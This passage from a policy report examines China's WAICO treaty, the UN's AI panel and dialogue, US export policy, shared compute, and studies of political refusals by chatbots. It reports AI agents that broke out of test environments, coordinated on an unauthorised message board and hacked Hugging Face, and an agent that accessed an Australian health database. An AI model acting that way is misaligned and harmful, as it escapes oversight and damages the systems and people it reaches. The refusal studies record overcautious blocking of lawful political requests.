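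One reason may be that the filter came too late. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same foundation as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not affect anything K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning might work better, but it would mean repeating the most expensive part of the training.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the filtered model and found it still formidable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filtered model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. A stricter filter would also have hindered defenders, who use the same skills to find and repair flaws. They include the security staff of small countries, who may not be able to afford a closed model.

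No measure can give users a permanent copy of a model and also let the developer withdraw it. But the delay between closed and open models is useful whether or not developers show restraint. The institute treats it as advance notice that open models will probably be able to do what the best closed models do today within months, without the same protections. In July it put the delay for hacking at four to seven months. A government can use that time to repair its systems if it has people who know how.

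## China's offer: the World AI Cooperation Organization and its programmes

A country with too few skilled people to repair its systems can train or hire more, or accept help from abroad. China already offers such help, and it wants to offer more through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. WAICO has 38 founding members, but its treaty was probably not yet in force as of early December 2026.

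### What the treaty sets up

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has published a commentary on the treaty's main articles. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

1. Develop and apply AI in a way that centres on people and makes it available to all.
2. Expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI.
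3. Bridge the AI divide by making the technology and its services more accessible.
4. Deal with the risks of AI together and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to run a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers, help members build capacity, coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source work. It is also to promote global governance in line with the UN's efforts and cooperate with other international organisations.

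None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, test a model before release or order a developer to stop. Members could agree on common safety standards, but Moonshot and Alibaba would have no new duties unless China's government imposed them. So WAICO is much better equipped to work on the gap between nations than on safety, the other condition for AI as a global public good.

The treaty creates a Council of all members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras finds no details of the chairperson's powers. The Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and other organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a European project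 that follows Chinese policy on technical standards.

Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. The treaty sets no entry criteria, such as a minimum standard of privacy law. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay any contributions it still owes.

### Thirty-eight founders and two ratifications

China's government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said then that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026 the emphasis had changed, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building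 for the Global South, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Training courses are easier to agree on than ethical guidelines, which may be one reason for the change.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries signed two weeks later. SESEC lists all 37, counting Russia as part of Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
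|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

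Guo said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members. Recruitment has therefore slowed, from eight new signatories in the first fortnight to one in the following three months. The 37 countries on SESEC's list don't include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Thailand is also missing, although its prime minister spoke at the conference where Xi announced WAICO.

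The populations of the 37 members add up to roughly 40% of the world's people, though SESEC cites a Chinese estimate of nearly half. More than two-fifths of their combined population lives in China. The members are even less equal in AI, where China is the only one that appears in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025.

Joining WAICO doesn't require a country to choose China over the United States. Three weeks before the signing in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's minister for AI signed an American-led agreement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, in Washington, according to Kazpravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). Kazakhstan's president then went to Shanghai and praised China's leadership.

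The treaty enters into force after three ratifications. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification. No third country appears to have followed by early December, though a small state could have done so unnoticed abroad.

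*Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, presents China's quick ratification as proof of its commitment. It argued in a November commentary that cooperation cannot wait because AI is advancing much faster than its governance, which is fragmented and gives developing countries too little say. The problem is real, but ratifying quickly was easy for China, which proposed the organisation and will host it. Ratification by Brazil or Indonesia would be better evidence that WAICO matters to its members.

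### How the Council votes

The Council can decide only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. It tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Assuming one vote per member, the rule works like this:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends | Members who can block a decision if everyone attends |
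|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 38 members, the Council needs two-thirds, or 26, for a quorum. If only 26 attend, two-thirds of them, or 18, can carry a decision, which is fewer than half of all members. Thirteen members can block a decision by voting against it at a fully attended session, or by staying away and leaving the Council without a quorum.

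Magliveras gives lower numbers: 13 votes in an organisation of 29 members, and a single vote in one of three. These figures seem to be rounded down, because 13 votes out of 20 are 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one out of two is half. They would be right if one of the members present abstained, since abstentions don't usually count as voting.

Magliveras is still right to worry about a tiny organisation. If Laos became the third country to ratify, China and Russia could outvote it whenever all three attended and couldn't agree, and they would still have a quorum if Laos stayed away. The Council has to adopt financial regulations and set members' contributions, and will presumably write its rules of procedure too. Two countries could therefore set the rules for an organisation meant for the whole world. They have good reason to wait, because Brazil and South Africa might not ratify the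 treaty if the first two members had already made all the rules. Once all 38 countries have joined, China will need at least 17 other votes to pass anything.

### Who pays

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal union places countries in ten classes, plus one for the least developed. WAICO's Council may also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford. Magliveras sees no clear reason for choosing this model. It may appeal because nearly every country already belongs to the postal union, so WAICO can start from existing classes instead of negotiating its own.

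Under a scale of this kind, one member's share of the budget can be much larger than its share of the votes. In an invented example, China pays 50 units, six larger members pay 10 each, and the other 31 pay 1 each. China then supplies 50 of 141 units, or 35% of the budget, and has one vote in 38. If it also donates a sum equal to all 38 contributions combined, its share rises to 68%. The other members could outvote China on a programme, but they would need other funding for anything it declined to support.

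The treaty allows governments, companies, individuals and other organisations to give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. The second condition will be hard to apply. If Huawei paid for a course in running data centres and taught it on Huawei equipment, Kenyan technicians would learn useful skills, and Huawei would gain future customers. The Council would have to decide whether this distorts the aim of bridging the AI divide, which is a matter of opinion.

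WAICO is also allowed to keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean it can sell services to members and others. Selling services could make it less dependent on donors, but would also give it a reason to favour customers who can pay over its many poor members.

### Measuring the pledges

The Chinese government's main pledges alongside the treaty are 5,000 training places over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups of countries.

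The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members, so an equal split would give each seven or eight. If China offered places only to the 37 other members of WAICO, each would get 27. Seven a year would be a lot for Dominica, with some 70,000 people, but almost nothing for Ethiopia, with more than 130 million.

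The value of the 5,000 places also depends on the type of course. They add up to about 190 years of study if each is a two-week seminar, or 10,000 years if each is a two-year master's degree. At an assumed $20,000 per place, the programme would cost $100 million, less than Tencent plans to spend on its cloud business in Saudi Arabia.

Even a few training places can help if a government uses them well. An equal division gives each country about 37 trained people over five years, enough to staff a small computer security team. But a government may notice little difference if the 37 are officials from different ministries who each attend one seminar, or if most later take jobs abroad. The number of former trainees still working in their own countries after three years would measure success better than the number of places.

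The weather-warning system Mazu, named after a Chinese sea goddess, has achieved the most so far. It was already providing data to about 150 countries and regions before WAICO existed. The pledge covers only 30, so it presumably involves more than data, such as a complete system for a country's own weather service. Neither number measures how many people received a warning in time to act on it. A coastal village also needs a working phone network or siren, and somewhere safe to go.

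The cooperation centres are the hardest pledge to assess. A centre shared by a whole region could train teachers and test models in languages with too few speakers for any one country to fund the work alone. It could also be an office that does little more than host a few delegations a year. Telling the two apart would require the centres' staff lists and budgets, not just the number of centres.

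WAICO has no results yet, which is unsurprising because its treaty has not yet received a third ratification. Any results China's AI programmes have achieved abroad so far came without WAICO's involvement.

### Supporters and critics

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Kazakh president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Their support is useful to WAICO but was easy to give, since Guterres was a guest at a Chinese conference and Tokayev's government had just signed the treaty. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO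 is open to every state, but the United States, where most of the companies that build frontier models are based, has not joined.

CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová sees WAICO as a way to bring together work that China already does with individual countries. The pledges support this view. Mazu is older than WAICO, and China itself promised the training places and regional centres, which it could provide even if the treaty never entered into force.

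A container can still be useful. A small foreign ministry that negotiates alone with China has little bargaining power and may not know what its neighbours were offered. In a council of 38, Lesotho can compare terms with Zambia and Mozambique, and the three can ask for the same changes. Blablová's description would be less accurate if WAICO ran a project that several members paid for, or that helped a country where China had no programme before.

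Michael Caster, who works on China for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, regards WAICO as a channel for norms that put governments' authority over AI ahead of users' rights. His view has some basis in the treaty, which stresses national sovereignty and gives WAICO the task of coordinating members' rules and standards. All of WAICO's members are governments, and many restrict speech at home.

One reply is that every intergovernmental organisation, including the UN, consists of governments. Another is that the voting rule gives some protection to members who disagree with China. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya could block a standard they disliked if they found nine allies.

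But standards can also spread without a vote. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards", given that most members have limited technology of their own. If a company, whether Chinese or American, supplies a ministry's cloud, models and training, the ministry will probably adopt that company's technical standards, whatever the Council decides.

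Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could go further and issue binding principles on AI without negotiating another treaty. The UN has no plans for binding rules, so WAICO's would be hard to ignore in any later talks. This seems unlikely to happen soon, because members can leave with a year's notice and a government that joined for the training places may not welcome binding rules.

Many countries cannot afford the best American models, as Kendra Schaefer points out. This helps to explain why so many governments signed, but it is a better reason to use Chinese models than to join WAICO. Singapore's national AI programme and a Ugandan team both built on Alibaba's Qwen, and neither country is among the 37 on SESEC's list. The treaty's list of functions also does not include supplying the chips that a large model needs, which for many countries cost more than the model.

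### Public good, club good or aid?

WAICO and the pledges around it involve several kinds of good:

| What is on offer | Does one country's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep countries out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards and test methods | No | No | Public |
| Broadcast weather warnings | No | No | Public |
| Platform matching needs with suppliers | Hardly | Yes | Club |
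| Training places | Yes | Yes | Private, given as aid |
| Computers and staff for a warning system | Yes | Yes | Private, given as aid |
| Votes in the Council | Yes | Yes | Private, though any state may apply |

The matching platform is a club good if only members can use it. Unlike most club goods, it becomes more useful as more members join, because each brings needs and suppliers that can be matched with those of the others. WAICO therefore has a reason to let outsiders use it too, which would make it more like a public good.

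Each member's voting power, by contrast, shrinks as others join. When membership grew from 29 to 38, each country's share of the votes fell from 3.4% to 2.6%. Members should therefore prefer a small organisation if they want influence and a large one if they want trading partners.

The most concrete items are aid, in the form of rival goods that China pays for and can direct to the countries it chooses. A country short of engineers may gain more from 30 training places than from another free model it can't run. But aid depends on the donor's budget and goodwill, and a recipient that offends the donor can lose it, whereas a published standard remains available to everyone, including governments that have fallen out with China.

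WAICO can produce some public goods cheaply. Kenya and Tanzania are both founding members, and many of their nurses and patients speak Swahili. The developers of the midwives' assistant in Zanzibar, Tanzania, have yet to test it in Swahili. WAICO could pay doctors in the two countries to write 2,000 medical questions in Swahili, with answers that follow national guidelines. At an assumed $50 a question, that would cost $100,000, as much as five of the training places priced above. The doctors could publish most of the questions and keep some back, so that developers could not train their models on the whole test. Health ministries could then check Chinese, American and local models before buying them, and Uganda could use the published questions without joining WAICO.

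## The United Nations route and the American alternative

A country that stays out of WAICO can still join the UN's talks on AI, which are open to all 193 member states. But the UN has no working fund for closing the AI divide and no power over the companies that build frontier models. The United States, where most of those companies are based, rejects the idea that any world body should govern AI and offers to sell other countries American technology instead.

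### A panel that advises and a dialogue that discusses

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for non-military AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their mandates.

The Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 experts for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity. They must declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold about four of the 40 seats between them, although their countries make nearly all frontier models.

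Each year the Panel summarizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it may also write shorter thematic briefs. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can report that a safeguard often fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one. The resolution does not give them the right to test a company's model or see its records.

The Panel can still draw attention to what it learns. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a brief the Panel issued in September 2026. The brief detailed how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But the Panel had no power to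 order OpenAI to change its tests.

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Participants discuss safety, human rights, capacity and open models but don't adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. The next pair, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

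Their results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms, so any government that dislikes the Panel's findings could have an early chance to weaken the Panel.

The UN Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources", plus any voluntary donations, and those resources are shrinking. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that António Guterres warned in January of the UN's "imminent financial collapse", citing record levels of unpaid contributions.

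These limits probably made it easier for governments to agree, since a government gives up little by accepting a body that cannot bind it. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The UN's climate panel has had great influence without the power to make rules, but it studies a system that changes over decades. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking, in November, so an annual report on AI can be out of date before governments have discussed it.

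### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. An extract from their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

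1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
2. Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
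4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The emphasis on capacity fits the evidence from Kenya and elsewhere that people need skills to benefit from access. But "convergence" is the co-chairs' description of what they heard, and it doesn't commit anyone to anything. In the second area, they call investment essential but don't say who should pay for it.

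The four areas also omit loss of control, although the Panel presented a preliminary report at the same meeting. The report warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The imbalance may reflect who attended the meeting. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that more than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent written submissions beforehand, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first.

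The South African site IT-Online quotes Tammsaar as saying that the world must start turning AI into "a global public good that benefits all of humanity", with "safety by design and meaningful human oversight". This is close to Xi's claim with its two conditions, but Tammsaar is a diplomat from a country in the European Union and NATO, so China is not alone in using the phrase.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Chatham House therefore recommends starting with routine technical work. It supports Costa Rica's suggestion that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. A published reporting form costs almost nothing and is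 a public good in the economists' sense. If Kenya and Brazil used the same form, a hospital in Kisumu that discovered a faulty model could warn one in Recife the same day.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to provide that oversight.

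### Three billion dollars, if anyone gives it

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI, which he described in the UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" ones with few experts and unstable electricity to those that develop frontier systems. The fund would focus on the two lowest tiers, where investors see too little return. It would aim to give each country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and usable models, along with a national strategy.

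The report suggests an initial $1–3 billion to help a group of countries move up a tier in two to four years. Guterres set the target at $3 billion in a February 2026 speech published by the UN, and pointed out that this is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue.

The money would be useful to the countries that received it. The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries, including the least developed, landlocked and small island states, and an equal split over four years would give each about $8 million a year. At the rent assumed earlier, a country could use the sixteen accelerators that run Kimi K3 for about $420,000 a year and have more than $7.5 million left for teachers, data and internet connections.

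Raising the money is harder, because every contribution would be voluntary. One idea is for big technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites as an encouraging precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take over twenty years. The ticket charge also had an advantage over donations, because in France, for example, it is a tax, so no airline can undercut its rivals by refusing to collect it. A platform that declined to donate would keep the money and still gain any new customers the fund created.

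The report also considers bonds like those that finance vaccines. Donors would promise payments over 10 to 20 years, and investors would advance the money now. The report suggests data centres as a use, but this financing makes more sense for a vaccine that protects a child for life, because donors could still be paying for chips long after the recipients had discarded them.

In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. Nominating a centre is easier than giving money, since a government can choose a university institute it already runs. No government or company appears to have pledged anything to the fund by early December.

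The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that the world must move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for the fund and for technology transfer that is obligatory for states, rather than on the "mutually agreed terms" of the 2024 resolutions. The UN cannot impose such a duty on a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

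The South Centre also wants countries to treat the data that trains AI as a sovereign resource. That would give them more leverage in negotiations, since a developer who needs Hausa medical records would have to offer something in return. But sharing text and recordings does not use them up, and Hausa speakers already get worse answers from small models partly because so little digital text exists in Hausa. If Nigeria kept its data from foreign developers and could not afford to train models itself, its own patients would be worse off.

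### What Washington rejects and what it sells

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He had said much the same at the Security Council in September 2025, a month after the United States let resolution 79/325 pass. A year after that Security Council meeting, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

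China's government, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes. The difference is partly that China has less to lose from such oversight. It has only one vote in the General Assembly, but most UN members are developing countries that want what China says it wants, and the strongest models, which any oversight would reach first, are American.

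The United States objects to a central authority but is open to cooperation, and prefers to choose its partners case by case. It endorsed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi and later agreed with China to set up a channel on AI safety. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the United States was discussing with allies how to respond to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

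American policy is to sell AI to other countries. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting complete American systems, from chips to applications, to allies and partners so that they don't turn to rivals. It also calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls and encourages American companies to publish open-weight models. Basu reads the plan's diplomacy as limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. But the plan treats exports as a way to win allies, so this reading is fair only if exports don't count as diplomacy.

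An executive order issued the same month created a programme to promote these exports. Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and other help. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented American technology as the basis for "real AI sovereignty", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. A country has a kind of sovereignty if it owns American servers and runs them with its own staff, but much less if it rents an American service.

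The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to cover the supply chain. Its members promise to cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and computing that AI needs, and to depend less on suppliers who might use that dependence against them. Britain has signed, and India joined in February 2026. The founders were mostly countries with something to contribute, such as Japan and South Korea, which make chips or the materials for them. A country without minerals, factories or money to invest has little to offer the group.

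The same government restricts what foreigners can buy, and its rules change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, but the deal excluded Nvidia's newest chips. Blablová of CEIAS notes that some of Anthropic's models later briefly needed export licences too.

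### Fast, but revocable

The best argument for the American route is speed. UN members agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and it took them 22 months to hold a two-day meeting. In that time, hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots. A company that wants customers in Brazil has its own reasons to improve its product's Portuguese, train local technicians and cut its prices. Three or four allies can also settle a dispute over chip supplies faster than 193 governments can.

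Markets move quickly where customers can pay. In the UN's lowest tier, according to the secretary-general's report, private companies' involvement in building AI capacity is "extremely low to non-existent". American exports may help Kazakhstan a great deal but do almost nothing for a Malawian clinic without reliable electricity. The UN's fund is meant for such places, but it doesn't exist yet, so the argument that American exports are faster holds there too, though only because there is no alternative.

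American officials also argue that restrictions keep dangerous abilities from adversaries. Fewer chips mean fewer and smaller training runs, and a lead of even a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems. Kimi K3 did worse than the best American models in the simulated network attack, which is consistent with this argument. Critics can reply that Chinese models trail by only months despite years of chip controls. Neither observation settles the matter, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without the controls.

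Even if that argument is sound, it justifies only keeping technology from adversaries, and the restrictions have sometimes affected other countries too. A Kenyan ministry that rents an American model has access on terms that others can change. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the American service costs the ministry 10 a year, an inferior but independent system would cost 14, and losing the American service without warning would cost 60 in disrupted work.

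| Chance of being cut off each year | Price | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The American service is the better buy until the risk of a cutoff reaches about 7%. At 10%, the ministry should stop using it, even though the price is the same and the service may never be cut off. Unpredictable rules therefore hurt American exporters as well as their customers, and a binding promise not to cut off hospitals would be worth as much as a discount.

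Open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo escape the objection, but a Chinese cloud service is as revocable as an American one.

### Countries that pool their computers

Some governments would rather not depend on either the United States or China. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers", could build competitive frontier models if they combined their computers and researchers. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a summary of that report, estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

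On those figures, all the countries outside the two leaders have about 10% between them. One project with a large part of that 10% might still match a single American laboratory for a while, because several competing companies share the American 75% and use much of it to serve customers. But the report concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the two leading countries, but this includes anyone who merely came from elsewhere, and some of them, such as a French scientist who has spent ten years in California, may not want to return.

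Pooling makes more sense for ordinary work. Suppose ten countries each need 100 accelerators for one month in every five, to adapt models to their languages. If each country buys its own, they need 1,000 in total, and each machine sits idle four months in five. If they take turns, 200 are enough. The saving disappears if they all need the machines at once, for example to update flood forecasts before the same rainy season, so the members have to agree in advance who goes first.

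Schemes of this kind are appearing. India's government plans to offer more than 38,000 of these chips as public infrastructure and has proposed a platform called Maitri for sharing access with others, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools that governments, companies and philanthropists would fund jointly. Chatham House points to Brazil, whose national plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that prices its services in local currencies. For a clinic with a budget in kwacha, the price of an American subscription doubles if the kwacha loses half its value against the dollar.

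A pool still needs a host country, which could shut out a member it had quarrelled with. It also needs chips, and most of the best ones are American designs that can't be exported without the US government's permission. Countries that pool their computing power become less dependent on foreign models and cloud companies, but for now they remain just as dependent on foreign chips.

### Three routes, four questions

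| | United Nations | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The regular UN budget and voluntary donors; $3 billion sought for a fund, no known pledges | Customers, with loans and guarantees from the US government | China for its own pledges; WAICO's members for its budget; customers for commercial projects |
| Who decides? | All states in the Assembly; donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives in the proposed fund | The US government on exports, companies on price and terms | WAICO's Council of members; China alone for its own pledges |
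| Who can be excluded? | No member state from the talks | Adversaries, people who can't pay, and others when the rules change | Countries that China leaves out of its aid; any state may apply to WAICO |
| What safety is required? | Nothing binding | No international standard; export rules concern who gets the technology | Nothing binding in WAICO; Chinese companies follow Chinese law |

Recipient countries have the most say in the UN General Assembly, where they have equal votes, but it has the least money and no chips to distribute. They have no vote on the terms that American companies set. WAICO is meant to offer both a vote and resources, but it has not started work, and China decides how much to contribute beyond its dues.

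Governments can combine Chinese, American and UN offers. Kazakhstan has signed agreements with both China and the United States, and a health ministry could send staff on a Chinese course, run an American open-weight model on a regional pool of computers and report faults on a UN form. This takes more staff time than relying on one supplier, and a small ministry may have only two people to do all this work.

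On 23 September 2026, as the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Australia is rich, an American ally and a member of Pax Silica, but nothing in the UN's mandates, WAICO's treaty or the American export programme would oblige a developer to warn a foreign government when this happens. The channel agreed between Washington and Beijing covers only those two governments.

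## What the public-good framing leaves out

A duty to warn foreign governments about faulty AI would help people whom AI harms by accident, but not people whose own government uses a system that works as intended against them.

AI can meet both conditions for a global public good and still leave people worse off. In a country where it is safe, reliable and controllable, and as widely available as anywhere else, the police could use dependable face recognition to identify everyone who attended a protest. A call centre could replace its staff with a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. A data centre could dry up a village well by drawing on the same groundwater.

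A defender of the argument could define "safe" as free of unacceptable harm and count these harms as unacceptable, but then the two conditions would be sufficient only by definition. If "safe" refers only to accidents and crime, they are not sufficient. The police chief and the protesters would disagree about whether the system was safe, and governments can all endorse the word partly because each decides what it covers.

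A better defence is that no public good guarantees justice. Street lights are worth having even though they help secret police follow people home. Likewise, the omissions make the idea of AI as a public good incomplete as a policy, but they are not a reason to reject it.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, question whether access to AI is always desirable. They object that the Geneva meeting treated a lack of AI as a deficit, which leaves out who profits from its spread and whether it works in development projects. AI sometimes does work in these projects, as with the text-message tutor in Ghana, but an education ministry should still ask what textbooks would have achieved for the same $5 per pupil.

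### Censorship and surveillance

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before public release. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American ones at most 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who was imprisoned in China, as a Japanese scientist.

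A newer experiment does more to rule out other explanations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, and changed only the names. The models refused this often in English:

| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
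|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the difference between the columns, because the same models received the same requests. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research showing that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about complaints.

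The experiment does not show that regulation caused the pattern. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues examined whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones about political requests in particular, compared with other harmful requests, and found no statistically significant difference. The effect may also be limited for users abroad. If the models treat Nairobi as they treated the foreign cities in the test, they would help a Kenyan trade unionist with a petition about three times in four.

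American models have a related problem. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical verses about various governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish political criticism, such as Thailand and China, and 14% of those about five freer ones, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Two of the ten models were Chinese, but several American ones showed the same gap:

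| Model | Restrictive places | Freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35% | 7% |
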